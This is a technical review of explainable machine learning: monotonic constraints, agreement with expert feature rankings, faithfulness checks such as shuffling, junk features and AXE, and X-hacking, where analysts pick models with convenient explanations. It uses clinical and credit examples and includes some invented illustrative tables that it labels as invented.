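The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the features on which a majority expected a consistent direction, then discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine features remained, all expected to lower the chance of survival as they increase: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and two grades of how abnormal the tumour cells look.

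The researchers then trained boosted-tree models with and without these nine constraints. The software enforces the constraints as it builds each tree, so a finished model cannot violate them. For each of 18 training-set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, they drew 300 training sets and tested the models on the same 17,087 other patients. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher chance of survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died.

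With 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models had a higher average AUC than the unconstrained ones. From 300 patients upwards, their AUC curves overlapped. In a single run with all 68,345 training patients, both models had an AUC of 0.77, yet the unconstrained one predicted that survival would rise with cancer stage or PSA over parts of their ranges. The difference between the two kinds of model in SHAP values shrank as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero.

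The expectations helped when data were scarce and did not lower AUC otherwise, as the theory predicts for correct constraints. But the study reports averages over many training sets and does not test whether each constrained model stays within a set tolerance. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot show whether the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

### Reversing the constraints

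These results could mean that the clinicians were right, or that any constraint would have been harmless with these data. To find out, the researchers reversed all nine directions, so that predicted survival could only rise with age, stage and the other constrained features. The reversed models performed significantly worse than the unconstrained ones at every training-set size, so not every constraint was harmless.

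Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, ran the same check on models of default and bankruptcy, choosing the directions of the constraints from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data. The table shows how much the constraints lowered AUC in XGBoost, one of the study's three boosted-tree packages, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's AUC.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | AUC lost, expected directions (95% interval) | AUC lost, reversed directions |
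|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% (0.1 to 0.2) | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% (0.1 to 0.3) | 21.2% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% (0.3 to 1.3) | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% (0.1 to 4.4) | about 4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% (−1.0 to 3.2) | 2.5% |

On the two largest datasets, enforcing the expected directions barely reduced accuracy, while enforcing the reverse directions reduced it much more. On German Credit, the test set of 300 cases was too small to show a loss of accuracy from either.

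The constraints reduced accuracy most clearly on Polish Bankruptcy. Averaged over the three packages, they lowered AUC by 2.4% and raised the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 12.9%, so checking only AUC would miss most of the damage. Some of the constraints may have the wrong direction. This is likelier than Koklev's explanation, that 41 constraints may be too many for a dataset of this size, because in theory correct constraints should help more when data are scarce. Many financial ratios overlap, and a ratio that predicts lower risk by itself may predict higher risk once the model takes a similar ratio into account. The small difference between the results with expected and reversed directions also suggests that some directions are wrong.

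Reversing every constraint at once can show that the expected directions are better overall than their opposites, but it could miss one wrong direction among nine. Reversing or removing one constraint at a time would find it.

### Whether clinicians preferred the constrained model

The prostate cancer researchers also tested whether clinicians could recognise the model that followed their expectations. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw two bar charts of SHAP values, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, and chose the better prediction. Each chart showed that model's five most important features. Each model was trained on 400 patients, and at that sample size both kinds performed about equally well.

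The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, with a 95% interval of 41.2% to 54.2%. They therefore showed no overall preference, even though the researchers had picked pairs of models with very different SHAP values.

The SHAP distance for a patient is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' SHAP values. It averaged 5.42 when clinicians chose the constrained model and 4.88 when they chose the other, with overlapping intervals. In a logistic regression that adjusted for the pair of models, the coefficient for distance was 0.2947 (p = 0.031), so each additional unit of distance raised the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 34%. The researchers conclude that clinicians can tell the models apart more easily when the explanations differ more.

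That is weak evidence of a preference. Since the overall rate was below 50%, the same regression implies that clinicians tended to choose the unconstrained model when the distance was small. They were no more confident when they chose the constrained model, and the regression did not adjust for differences among the six clinicians.

The bar charts may also have been the wrong way to reveal the violation. Each chart shows how much each feature raised or lowered one patient's prediction, but not how that prediction would change if the cancer stage were higher, which is what the constraints control. A curve of predicted survival against stage would have shown the violation directly.

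### When the test data are misleading too

A model may appear to lose accuracy because it has stopped using a pattern that won't hold in practice. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added details, such as a coloured square, that served as misleading clues to the label. They tested each model on images with the same clues as the training data, and on images where the clues were random.

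Several methods that used outlines of the clothes improved accuracy on the images with random clues but left it unchanged or lowered it on the other images. When the training data had no misleading clues, none of the methods made a notable difference.

Penalties on attributions raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, while training on extra images that showed only the clothes raised it by up to 4.8 points on average. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's weight by its accuracy on the random-clue images and then reported that same accuracy.

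### Pan Li's argument that there is no trade-off

Researchers disagree about whether explainable models must be less accurate (*Improving Explanations*, 2026). In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Pan Li (2026) argues that the trade-off is avoidable and arises because developers treat explanation and prediction as separate goals. Li's system, RashomonLLM, combines them. One language-model agent writes rules that describe patterns in labelled data, another uses the rules to make predictions, and a third studies the errors to guide revisions to the rules. The cycle repeats until the errors stop falling.

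A theorem supports the argument by putting an upper bound on how much worse a model guided by an explanation can be than the best model. The bound shrinks to zero as the explanation approaches the true relationship between features and outcome. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and that a nearly true explanation implies a nearly true distribution of the data. The second assumption is a large part of what one would want to prove.

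In a test with artificial credit scores, a language model's root mean square error was 5.97 without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation whose feature importances contained 10% noise, and 0.81 with the exact explanation. In predicting which bank customers would leave, RashomonLLM was 92.1% accurate, compared with 90.3% for the language model without explanations and 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition. In predicting clicks in a live-streaming app, it reached 77.1%, compared with 76.1% for the best specialised model. When Pan Li replaced the explanations with irrelevant text of the same length, accuracy fell to 71.1%, so the content of the explanations mattered.

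This is good evidence that writing an explanation need not reduce accuracy. It is only weak evidence about matching a ranking fixed in advance, because RashomonLLM revises its explanations whenever they lead to errors, while a credit officer's expected ranking stays the same and the model has to change to fit it. Li also defines a faithful explanation as one close to the true pattern in the data, rather than to anyone's expectation. The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect a benefit if the officer's ranking is true, but matching a wrong ranking may reduce accuracy. In the experiment with artificial credit scores, predictions became worse as the explanation moved away from the truth.

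### How to report the trade-off

The drop in accuracy depends on how closely the developer requires the explanations to match the expected ranking, so a curve of loss against agreement is more informative than a single figure. To draw the curve, the developer trains models at several penalty weights, or selects them from a pool at several loss limits, and measures each model's loss and exact ρ on the test set. Li and colleagues ran EXAGREE at three tolerances, which is a start on such a curve.

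Each point needs an interval. Koklev drew 1,000 random resamples of the test cases, scored both the constrained and unconstrained models on each one, and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. This accounts for chance variation in the test cases but not in training. The prostate cancer researchers covered variation in training by drawing 300 training sets of each size. A developer who can do even ten training runs per point should report how much they vary.

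The following invented results are for a lender that uses ten features and a 5% tolerance. Each ρ compares the model's feature ranking with the credit officer's.

| Model | Loss | Rise in loss (95% interval) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.400 | reference | 0.42 |
| Low penalty | 0.402 | 0.5% (−0.4 to 1.4) | 0.65 |
| Medium penalty | 0.408 | 2.0% (0.9 to 3.1) | 0.82 |
| High penalty | 0.428 | 7.0% (5.2 to 8.8) | 0.95 |
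| Logistic regression | 0.412 | 3.0% (1.6 to 4.4) | 0.78 |
| Medium penalty, reversed ranking | 0.436 | 9.0% (7.0 to 11.0) | −0.80 |

The medium penalty gives the best match within the tolerance, and even the upper end of the interval for its rise in loss is below 5%. The high penalty increases agreement by another 0.13, but it raises loss by 7.0% rather than 2.0%.

The table includes logistic regression because a simple model may make a more complex one unnecessary. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which the best ensemble was, on average, less than 5% more accurate than the main transparent model. Here, logistic regression has a higher loss and a lower ρ than the medium-penalty model. If it had matched that model on both, the lender should have preferred it because anyone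 can read its weights.

The reversed ranking is the control. Training a model to match it lowers accuracy by 9%, while training one to match the officer's ranking about as closely lowers it by 2%, which suggests that the officer's order fits the data better. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because training had to change the model's ranking much more to match the reversed one. The unconstrained model already has a ρ of 0.42 with the officer's ranking, and so −0.42 with its reverse.

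Shuffled rankings that also start at a ρ of about 0.42 are a stricter control. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) applies a similar idea to language models that learn to give reasons with their answers. On all but one test set, models trained on shuffled reasons were less robust than models trained on the original ones, so the benefit did not come merely from having something extra to learn. For the lender, if matching several shuffled rankings also lowers accuracy by about 2%, the loss from matching the officer's ranking is acceptable, but the data support that ranking no better than the shuffled ones.

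## Checking that the model relies on the features as its explanation says

A high agreement score can be misleading because the explainer may describe the model inaccurately, or because training may have changed the attributions more than the predictions. For example, an input gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, so a penalty on gradients can lower a feature's attribution without making the model rely on it less. People can also deliberately build models with misleading attributions.

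*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. Its example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written reasons to generate reasons for each decision. The text may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the system decided. An explainer's feature ranking is more closely connected to the model but still needs checking.

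### How far plausibility and faithfulness conflict

Li and colleagues prove that one explanation cannot match two different rankings, but they do not work out how close it can come to matching both. The answer follows from geometry, though this derivation is not from their paper. Subtracting the average rank from every rank turns a ranking into a vector, and Spearman's correlation between two rankings is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

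Let P be the explanation's plausibility, which is its correlation with the expected ranking. Let F be its faithfulness, which is its correlation with the true ranking of the model in use, and not of the original model as in EXAGREE's faithfulness score. Let S be the correlation between the expected ranking and the model's true one. The angle between two vectors is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third, so

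arccos(P) + arccos(F) ≥ arccos(S)

If P and F are equal, neither can exceed √((1 + S)/2).

| S | Highest equal score for P and F | Highest P when F is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| −0.3 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The lowest S in Li and colleagues' tests with random preferences was −0.30, so no explanation of the original regression could have scored above 0.59 on both measures.

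With few features, an explanation without ties may not reach the bound. Suppose a credit officer expects payment history, income and loan size, in that order, but the model relies most on income, then payment history, then loan size. S is then 0.5, and an explanation that ties the top two features scores 0.87 on both measures. Every explanation without ties scores 0.5 or less on at least one of them.

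Li and colleagues' appendix also relates the three scores, in the formula S = P + F − I. For n features with expected ranks k, displayed ranks e and true ranks t, they define

I = 6 Σ(kᵢ − eᵢ)(tᵢ − eᵢ) ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

The formula omits a constant, and its last term has the wrong sign and size. Expanding the squares in Spearman's formula gives, when there are no ties,

S = P + F − 1 + 2I

If all three rankings are identical, I is 0 and the three scores are 1, as the corrected formula requires. The printed formula gives S = 2.

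Changing only the explanation leaves S the same. A poor explanation can still improve on both measures, but once it reaches the bound, raising its plausibility lowers its faithfulness. Changing the model can raise S and, with it, both scores. This is the main argument for choosing a different model rather than a different explainer.

But a developer needs the model's true ranking to calculate F, and this ranking is easy to read only from simple models such as linear regressions. For other models, the developer has to test the ranking indirectly.

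### Trying explainers outside the objective

The check that takes the least work is to score the model with explainers that played no part in selecting or training it. The developer should do the same for the reference model and compare the gains. In this invented example, a lender trained two models with a penalty on input gradients:

| Explainer | ρ, reference model | ρ, model A | ρ, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
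| Input gradients | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Permutation importance | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Model A passes because its agreement rose under all three explainers. Model B fails because its agreement rose a lot only under the explainer used in the penalty. The gain in agreement is more informative than the score, because explainers can disagree even about a simple model.

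Some explainers are also too similar to count as independent checks. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that LIME, SHAP and gradients can all be described as linear fits to the model around a case, with different choices of nearby points. If training used gradients, permutation importance is therefore a better check than another gradient method. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their method, PEAR, also raised agreement between explainers that its loss did not include, but they caution that such agreement does not by itself make a model more interpretable.

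### Removing or shuffling features

A more direct check is to shuffle the features and measure how much the predictions change. The developer keeps the model fixed and shuffles the top-ranked feature, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. The developer then repeats the process from the bottom of the ranking. If the ranking is right, predictions change quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The model fails the check if shuffling its supposedly most important feature hardly changes the predictions, or if shuffling the features at the bottom changes them a lot.

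Retraining without a feature shows whether other features can replace it, not whether the finished model uses it. If the agreement score already relies on permutation importance, shuffling one feature at a time mostly repeats that measurement, so shuffling groups of features is more informative. For example, if a model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, shuffling one of these may have little effect while shuffling both has a large one.

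Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) developed five tests of this kind in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. In metamorphic testing, which is used when nobody knows the correct output of a piece of software, the tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality. They kept the models whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine, all tree-based. They then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test cases and compared the effects with the SHAP and LIME attributions.

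The table shows how often each expectation failed.

| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature affects the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
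| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Across all features, the rank correlation between attributions and effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the house data, but about 0.3 for both on the wine data. Random attributions scored about 0. The explainers' attributions were therefore informative, but a developer could not rely on their full ranking of features for the wine models.

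The third expectation matters most for choosing between models. If a lender picks a model because SHAP ranks payment history first, and rejects another because SHAP ranks income first, the two models should differ in their sensitivity to those features, but in this study such pairs usually did not. The expectation requires two comparisons to come out right, so it would fail 75% of the time if both were coin tosses, and the observed failure rates are close to that. The evidence is limited, however, because only 3% to 12% of the pairs had different top features.

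The tests can also fail when the explanation is correct. Suppose a linear model has coefficients of 0.6 for income and 0.3 for payment history. An applicant's income is 0.1 standard deviations above average, and their payment history is 2 below. SHAP attributes 0.06 to income and −0.6 to payment history, so it ranks payment history first. But shifting income moves the prediction twice as much as shifting payment history by the same amount. The results differ because SHAP measures the effect of the applicant's distance from the average, while a fixed shift measures the slope. This may partly explain why LIME, which estimates something closer to a slope, did slightly better. Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the explainer failed, and note that shifted inputs may be unrealistic.

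A developer can reduce the mismatch by replacing a feature with its average value when testing SHAP, and by shuffling strongly correlated features together.

### Adding junk features

To test the whole procedure, the developer adds columns of random numbers to the data, repeats the training or selection, and checks that these random features rank near the bottom. If one ranks above a feature that the stakeholder expects to matter, either the model has fitted noise or the explainer is unreliable. This happened more often after PEAR training on one of its three datasets. The agreement penalty should exclude the random features, because pushing them down the ranking would make the model pass automatically.

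A stricter version trains the model to rank a random feature first. In the linear example with uncorrelated income and payment history, the best model has a squared error of 0.5. Giving a random feature a coefficient at least as large as any other would raise the error to 0.68 or more, because it adds noise to the predictions. If a penalty can make the random feature rank first with almost no increase in error, it can change the attributions without changing what the model relies on. A match with the credit officer's ranking would then be weak evidence that the model relies on the features in that order.

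### Testing on shifted data

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that models may make similar predictions for one range of inputs and different ones for another. When features are correlated, these differences appear mainly among applicants for whom the features push the prediction in opposite directions, so the developer should check those applicants.

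In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the reference model has coefficients of 0.6 for income and 0.3 for payment history, and the chosen model is supposed to have 0.25 and 0.65. For an applicant 0.3 standard deviations above average on income and 0.3 below on payment history, the reference model predicts repayment 0.09 above average, while the chosen model should predict it 0.12 below. If the chosen model's predictions for such applicants still follow income, the new ranking doesn't describe its behaviour.

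If both features are normally distributed, about 14% of applicants are above average on one and below average on the other, mostly by small amounts. A lender may need several thousand cases to see the difference clearly. Data from another region or period can help if the usual link between the features is weaker there. Ross and colleagues ran a test of this kind with grey squares. They made the shade random, which exposed a network's reliance on it.

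The failure to look for is a prediction that follows a low-ranked feature when a high-ranked one points to a different outcome. A drop in accuracy alone does not show that a model violates the ranking, because a model can rely on the right features and still predict badly when their relationship to the outcome changes.

### Scoring an explanation without an ideal ranking

Rawal and colleagues object to judging explanations by their similarity to an ideal one. They propose three principles for a score: it should allow the best explanation to differ between cases, allow it to differ between models, and not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. Comparison with a fixed ranking violates the second principle, because the ranking is the same for every model.

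Scoring explanations against a linear model's own coefficients still hides large differences between models. Rawal and colleagues compare models with coefficients of (0.7, 0.3), (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01). In all four, both coefficients are positive and the first is larger, so an explanation gets the same scores on the usual agreement metrics whichever model it describes. The 2026 paper applies this argument to Rashomon sets. With a fixed ideal, the same explanation scores well for every model, but a developer choosing between the models needs to see how they differ.

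The objection is right about faithfulness, since a credit officer's ranking contains no information about the model. The developer can still use the ranking to choose a model, because it describes what the officer wants, but needs a separate score for the explanation's faithfulness.

Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. It works as follows:

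1. For one case, take the n features with the largest attributions.
2. Find the k cases most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Do this for every case and report how often the prediction equals the model's actual output.

Repeating the calculation for every n and taking the area under the resulting curve makes the score sensitive to the whole order. The published algorithm does not mention excluding a case from its own neighbours. An implementation should exclude it, because otherwise any explanation gets a nearly perfect score when k = 1.

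In an artificial example, a model uses only the first of two features. An explanation that ranks this feature first has an AXE score of about 1, while one that ranks the other feature first scores about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on ten models of credit, reoffending and crime. Each model based its predictions on a protected feature, gender or race, but caused SHAP or LIME to rank a harmless feature as most important. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones for all ten models. The correct explanations scored at least 0.955, and the false ones at most 0.765. Li and colleagues had used two other scores to evaluate EXAGREE. The one that disturbs the high-ranked features failed this test for three of the ten models, and the one that disturbs the low-ranked features failed it for seven.

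This result is strong, but the case was easy because each model relied on one feature and each explanation emphasised one. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a model approves applicants with above-average income, and the debt-to-income ratio has a correlation of −0.9 with income. An explanation that wrongly ranks the ratio first would still score about 0.86, or 0.95 if the correlation were −0.99. So AXE is least able to detect a wrong ranking when features are correlated, which is also when alternative rankings are easiest to find.

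The AXE score also depends on how common each decision is. If a model approves 90% of applicants, even an irrelevant feature can score about 0.9. A developer should therefore compare the score with that of random rankings, and use the other checks for correlated features.

### Whether a faithful ranking describes the data

A ranking can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data.

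To see how often this works, the researchers simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, using known functions to generate the outcomes. They trained an accurate model on each dataset and computed two scores. Strength alignment is the Spearman correlation between the model's feature ranking and the true function's ranking. Direction alignment is how often the attributions imply the right direction of change in the outcome when a feature's value changes. Both scores were high on average, but SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5 on the worst datasets. Correlation between features was the main data characteristic that lowered alignment.

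In practice, nobody knows the true function, so Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that an analyst can measure. They calculated how much equally accurate models agreed in their feature rankings (explanation agreement) and in their predictions (prediction agreement). The table shows how strongly each correlated with alignment.

| Explainer | Type of agreement between models | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
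|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanation | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Prediction | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanation | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Prediction | 0.131 | 0.023 |

The correlation of 0.792 means that when accurate models agreed more about the ranking, their SHAP rankings also tended to be closer to the true one. It does not measure how much the models agreed. Squaring the correlations shows that explanation agreement accounts for about 63% of the variation in strength alignment for SHAP and 48% for LIME. It is much less informative about direction alignment. For SHAP, prediction agreement was slightly more informative about direction, although Wang and colleagues describe explanation agreement as consistently more informative.

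A match with the officer's ranking is therefore weakest as evidence about default when accurate models disagree most about the ranking. A lender checking for this disagreement should compare models trained only for accuracy, because models selected or trained to match the officer's ranking will agree with each other as a result.

High agreement can also come from the explainer. On the wine data, Spieker and colleagues found that LIME gave all 27 of their models the same top feature in almost every case, while SHAP gave different top features in 12% of the pairs. They could not tell whether LIME's top feature dominated in the models or LIME failed to show differences between them.

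### Should plausibility be a goal?

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls plausibility a prerequisite for understanding an explanation. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples connected to patient care. AI experts in the same study warned that a false explanation could be fatal in critical medical uses.

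Critics reply that an explanation can be plausible without describing the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image. Its output can look like a sensible explanation of an image classifier but has nothing to do with how the classifier works. According to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), some researchers argue that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness.

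*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) makes the most detailed case against plausibility. The paper argues that plausible explanations are sufficient for understanding but not necessary, and that they can raise trust in single decisions while damaging trust in the system as a whole when wrong predictions come with convincing explanations. It cites an experiment in which such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. The paper recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explainers. Plausibility was nevertheless the most common criterion among papers that measured the quality of a new explainer, appearing in 68 of 181.

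Much of this criticism concerns choosing an explainer for a fixed model, and that choice cannot change S. The 2023 paper accepts that optimising for plausibility may lead a model to learn features more like those people use, but denies that this improves the explainer. So the objection about faithfulness does not rule out choosing a model whose real ranking is closer to a doctor's or credit officer's, provided that the model passes the checks.

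The objection about wrong predictions still applies, because an odd explanation can be a useful sign that a prediction is wrong. Suppose a model is correct for 85% of applicants, and its explanations look plausible for 90% of the correct predictions but only 40% of the wrong ones. Among the predictions with plausible explanations, 93% are correct. If a developer then makes the explanations plausible for 95% of both groups, that figure falls to 85%, the model's overall accuracy, and the officer can no longer use the explanations' plausibility to spot mistakes.

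*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which discusses language models that explain their own answers, adds that a single reference explanation is a poor standard when several could be valid. This also applies to feature rankings, because experts rank features differently.

Both concerns are further reasons to match a ranking across the whole dataset rather than in every individual explanation, so that an unusual applicant can still get an unusual explanation. The developer should also compare how plausible the explanations are for correct and for wrong predictions, under both the old and new models. If the new model's explanations are equally plausible for both, the officer will have a harder time catching its errors, even though its agreement score is better.

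## Telling honest alignment from picking a convenient explanation

Suppose two lenders each train 200 models, discard those above a loss limit, and keep the one that best matches a feature ranking they wrote down at the start. One lender tells its credit officers that it picked this model from many equally accurate ones because it fits the way they assess applicants. The other tells a regulator that, according to its data, payment history drives default and postcode hardly matters, but doesn't mention the other 199 models. Both lenders ran the same optimisation and may have ended up with the same model.

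*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) names the second lender's practice and defines it as deliberately searching for a model that produces a desired explanation while keeping acceptable accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found that ordinary software makes this easy on many public datasets, but they present no evidence that anyone has done it in practice. Taken literally, their definition also covers the first lender and EXAGREE, since Li and colleagues openly set out to pick the near-optimal model whose explanations suit a stakeholder. But Sharma and colleagues also describe X-hacking as lying through omission, which the first lender did not do.

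The lenders differ in purpose, in what they disclose, and in what they use the explanation to prove. Outsiders can rarely establish the purpose, but they can check the other two.

### Convenient explanations without intent

An analyst can also end up with a convenient explanation by accident. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumour samples from normal ones, using 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak.

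Bensmail then simulated analysts who try a range of regularisation strengths, average the models' explanations and report the top 50 genes. Which model a report most resembled depended mainly on where the analyst had centred the range, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Eleven genes appeared only under the strongest regularisation. Reports from a conventional range included about three of these on average, compared with about nine when the analyst centred the range on the strongest settings. An analyst who expected these genes to matter could move the range, see them appear and regard the change as routine tuning. A lender should therefore disclose the settings it tried, even if it wasn't looking for any particular explanation.

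### Why a matched model is not evidence for the ranking

A lender that chooses a model because it ranks payment history first cannot then cite the model as proof that payment history matters most. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a related error, circular analysis or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Fresh data correct the inflated agreement score that comes from picking the best of many models, but they do not remove the circularity here, because a model selected for ranking payment history first will probably still do so on new applicants.

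Philosophers have long debated whether data can support a theory built to fit them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) presents both sides. Ronald Giere argued that such data cannot support the theory, because facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn that contains an unknown share of black tickets. If 30% of a large number of draws are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black is well supported, even though it was based on those draws.

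Howson's example works because different draws would have led to a different hypothesis. The lender's search aims at the same ranking whatever the data show, and it fails only if no accepted model has that ranking. A match is therefore evidence only to the extent that the search could have failed. Suppose we give the officer's ranking a 50% chance of being right before the search:

| Features | Chance of a match if the ranking is right | Chance of a match if it is wrong | Chance that the ranking is right, after a match |
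|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly correlated | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Nearly uncorrelated | 95% | 20% | 83% |

When features are strongly correlated, a model that matches the expected ranking is easy to find, so finding one is almost no evidence that the ranking is right. A match is informative when the features are nearly uncorrelated, though a failed search would have been more informative still, lowering the probability that the ranking is right to 6%.

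Models trained only for accuracy provide a better test. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, distinguishes a hypothesis designed to fit the data from one that fits without being designed to. If the officer recorded a ranking before seeing the data, and most accuracy-only models show that ranking, the officer made a successful prediction. But because the models all learned from the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had learned from separate data.

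The lender can therefore make some claims about a matched model but not others:

| Claim | Does the matched model support it? |
|---|---|
| This model relies most on payment history | Yes, if it passes the tests of reliance |
| An accurate model can rank payment history first | Yes |
| Payment history is the best predictor of default | No, unless models trained only for accuracy agree |
| The lender's previous model relied most on payment history | No, because that was a different model |

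Researchers often make this kind of mistake without noticing. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that circular reasoning, in which existing knowledge is presented as new discovery, affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade.

### Measuring how much choice there is

A lender has more freedom to choose an explanation when the accepted models disagree more. *Equally Good, Yet Different* introduces ARSA ML, software that measures this disagreement with a score called XHack. For each feature, the software finds the share of near-optimal models that place it among their k most important features. The score is

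XHack = 1 − the largest of these shares

For example, suppose a lender has five accepted models and k is 2:

| Model | Most important feature | Second |
|---|---|---|
| A | Payment history | Income |
| B | Payment history | Debt |
| C | Payment history | Loan size |
| D | Income | Payment history |
| E | Income | Debt |

Payment history is among the top two features in four of the five models, income in three, debt in two and loan size in one. The largest share is therefore 80%, so XHack is 0.2.

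A score of 0 shows only that the accepted models share at least one top feature. The paper is wrong to interpret it as meaning that nobody can manipulate the explanation without losing performance. Suppose that model E instead ranks postcode first and payment history second. Payment history is now in every top two, so XHack falls to 0. But the lender can still present payment history, income or postcode as the most important feature. If postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the lender can keep it out of the top two by choosing any of the other four models.

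XHack also cannot reach 1, which the paper describes as the point where some model supports any desired story. Each model lists its top k of the p features, so the average feature appears in a share k/p of the lists, and the most common feature appears in at least that share. XHack is therefore at most 1 − k/p. With k = 3, the maximum is 0.4 for five features and 0.98 for 171, the smallest and largest feature counts in the paper's benchmark, so scores from datasets with different numbers of features are not on the same scale.

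The benchmark compares two automated machine-learning packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 binary classification datasets. Each had two hours for each of four cross-validation rounds. For most datasets, AutoGluon's XHack score was close to zero at small tolerances, while H2O's scores were higher and more varied. Both packages' scores rose with the tolerance. The researchers conclude that H2O users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking.

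That conclusion is premature because the researchers did not measure importance the same way for both packages. They used permutation importance for every AutoGluon model. For H2O, they used the package's own scores for most models, a weight-based measure for neural networks, and permutation importance for ensembles that combine other models. Some of the disagreement among H2O models may therefore come from the explainers. The researchers acknowledge this problem and the cap of 20 H2O models. They do not report the value of k, which affects the scores.

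For a lender with an expected ranking, the range of ρ among the accepted models is more useful than XHack. It covers the whole ranking and shows directly how much the lender could have changed the agreement score by choosing a different model.

### What an auditor can detect

Sharma and colleagues propose two ways to detect X-hacking. The first uses an explanation histogram. A reviewer with access to the data trains many plausible models, plots the distribution of their explanations and finds where the reported explanation lies. A position far in the tail is consistent with X-hacking. The second is to compare the analyst's code with the published description and with normal practice in the field. Software can do this by representing each analysis as a graph of its steps and counting the changes that separate two graphs. Sharma and colleagues caution that the reviewer's models may not be representative,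 and that published analyses may not follow best practice.

A histogram cannot distinguish X-hacking from honest alignment, because a model chosen for its high agreement should be in the tail either way. A position in the tail shows only that selection probably took place. That is consistent with the lender's account if it has already disclosed the selection, but a lender that presented the model as an ordinary choice needs to explain why the model is in the tail.

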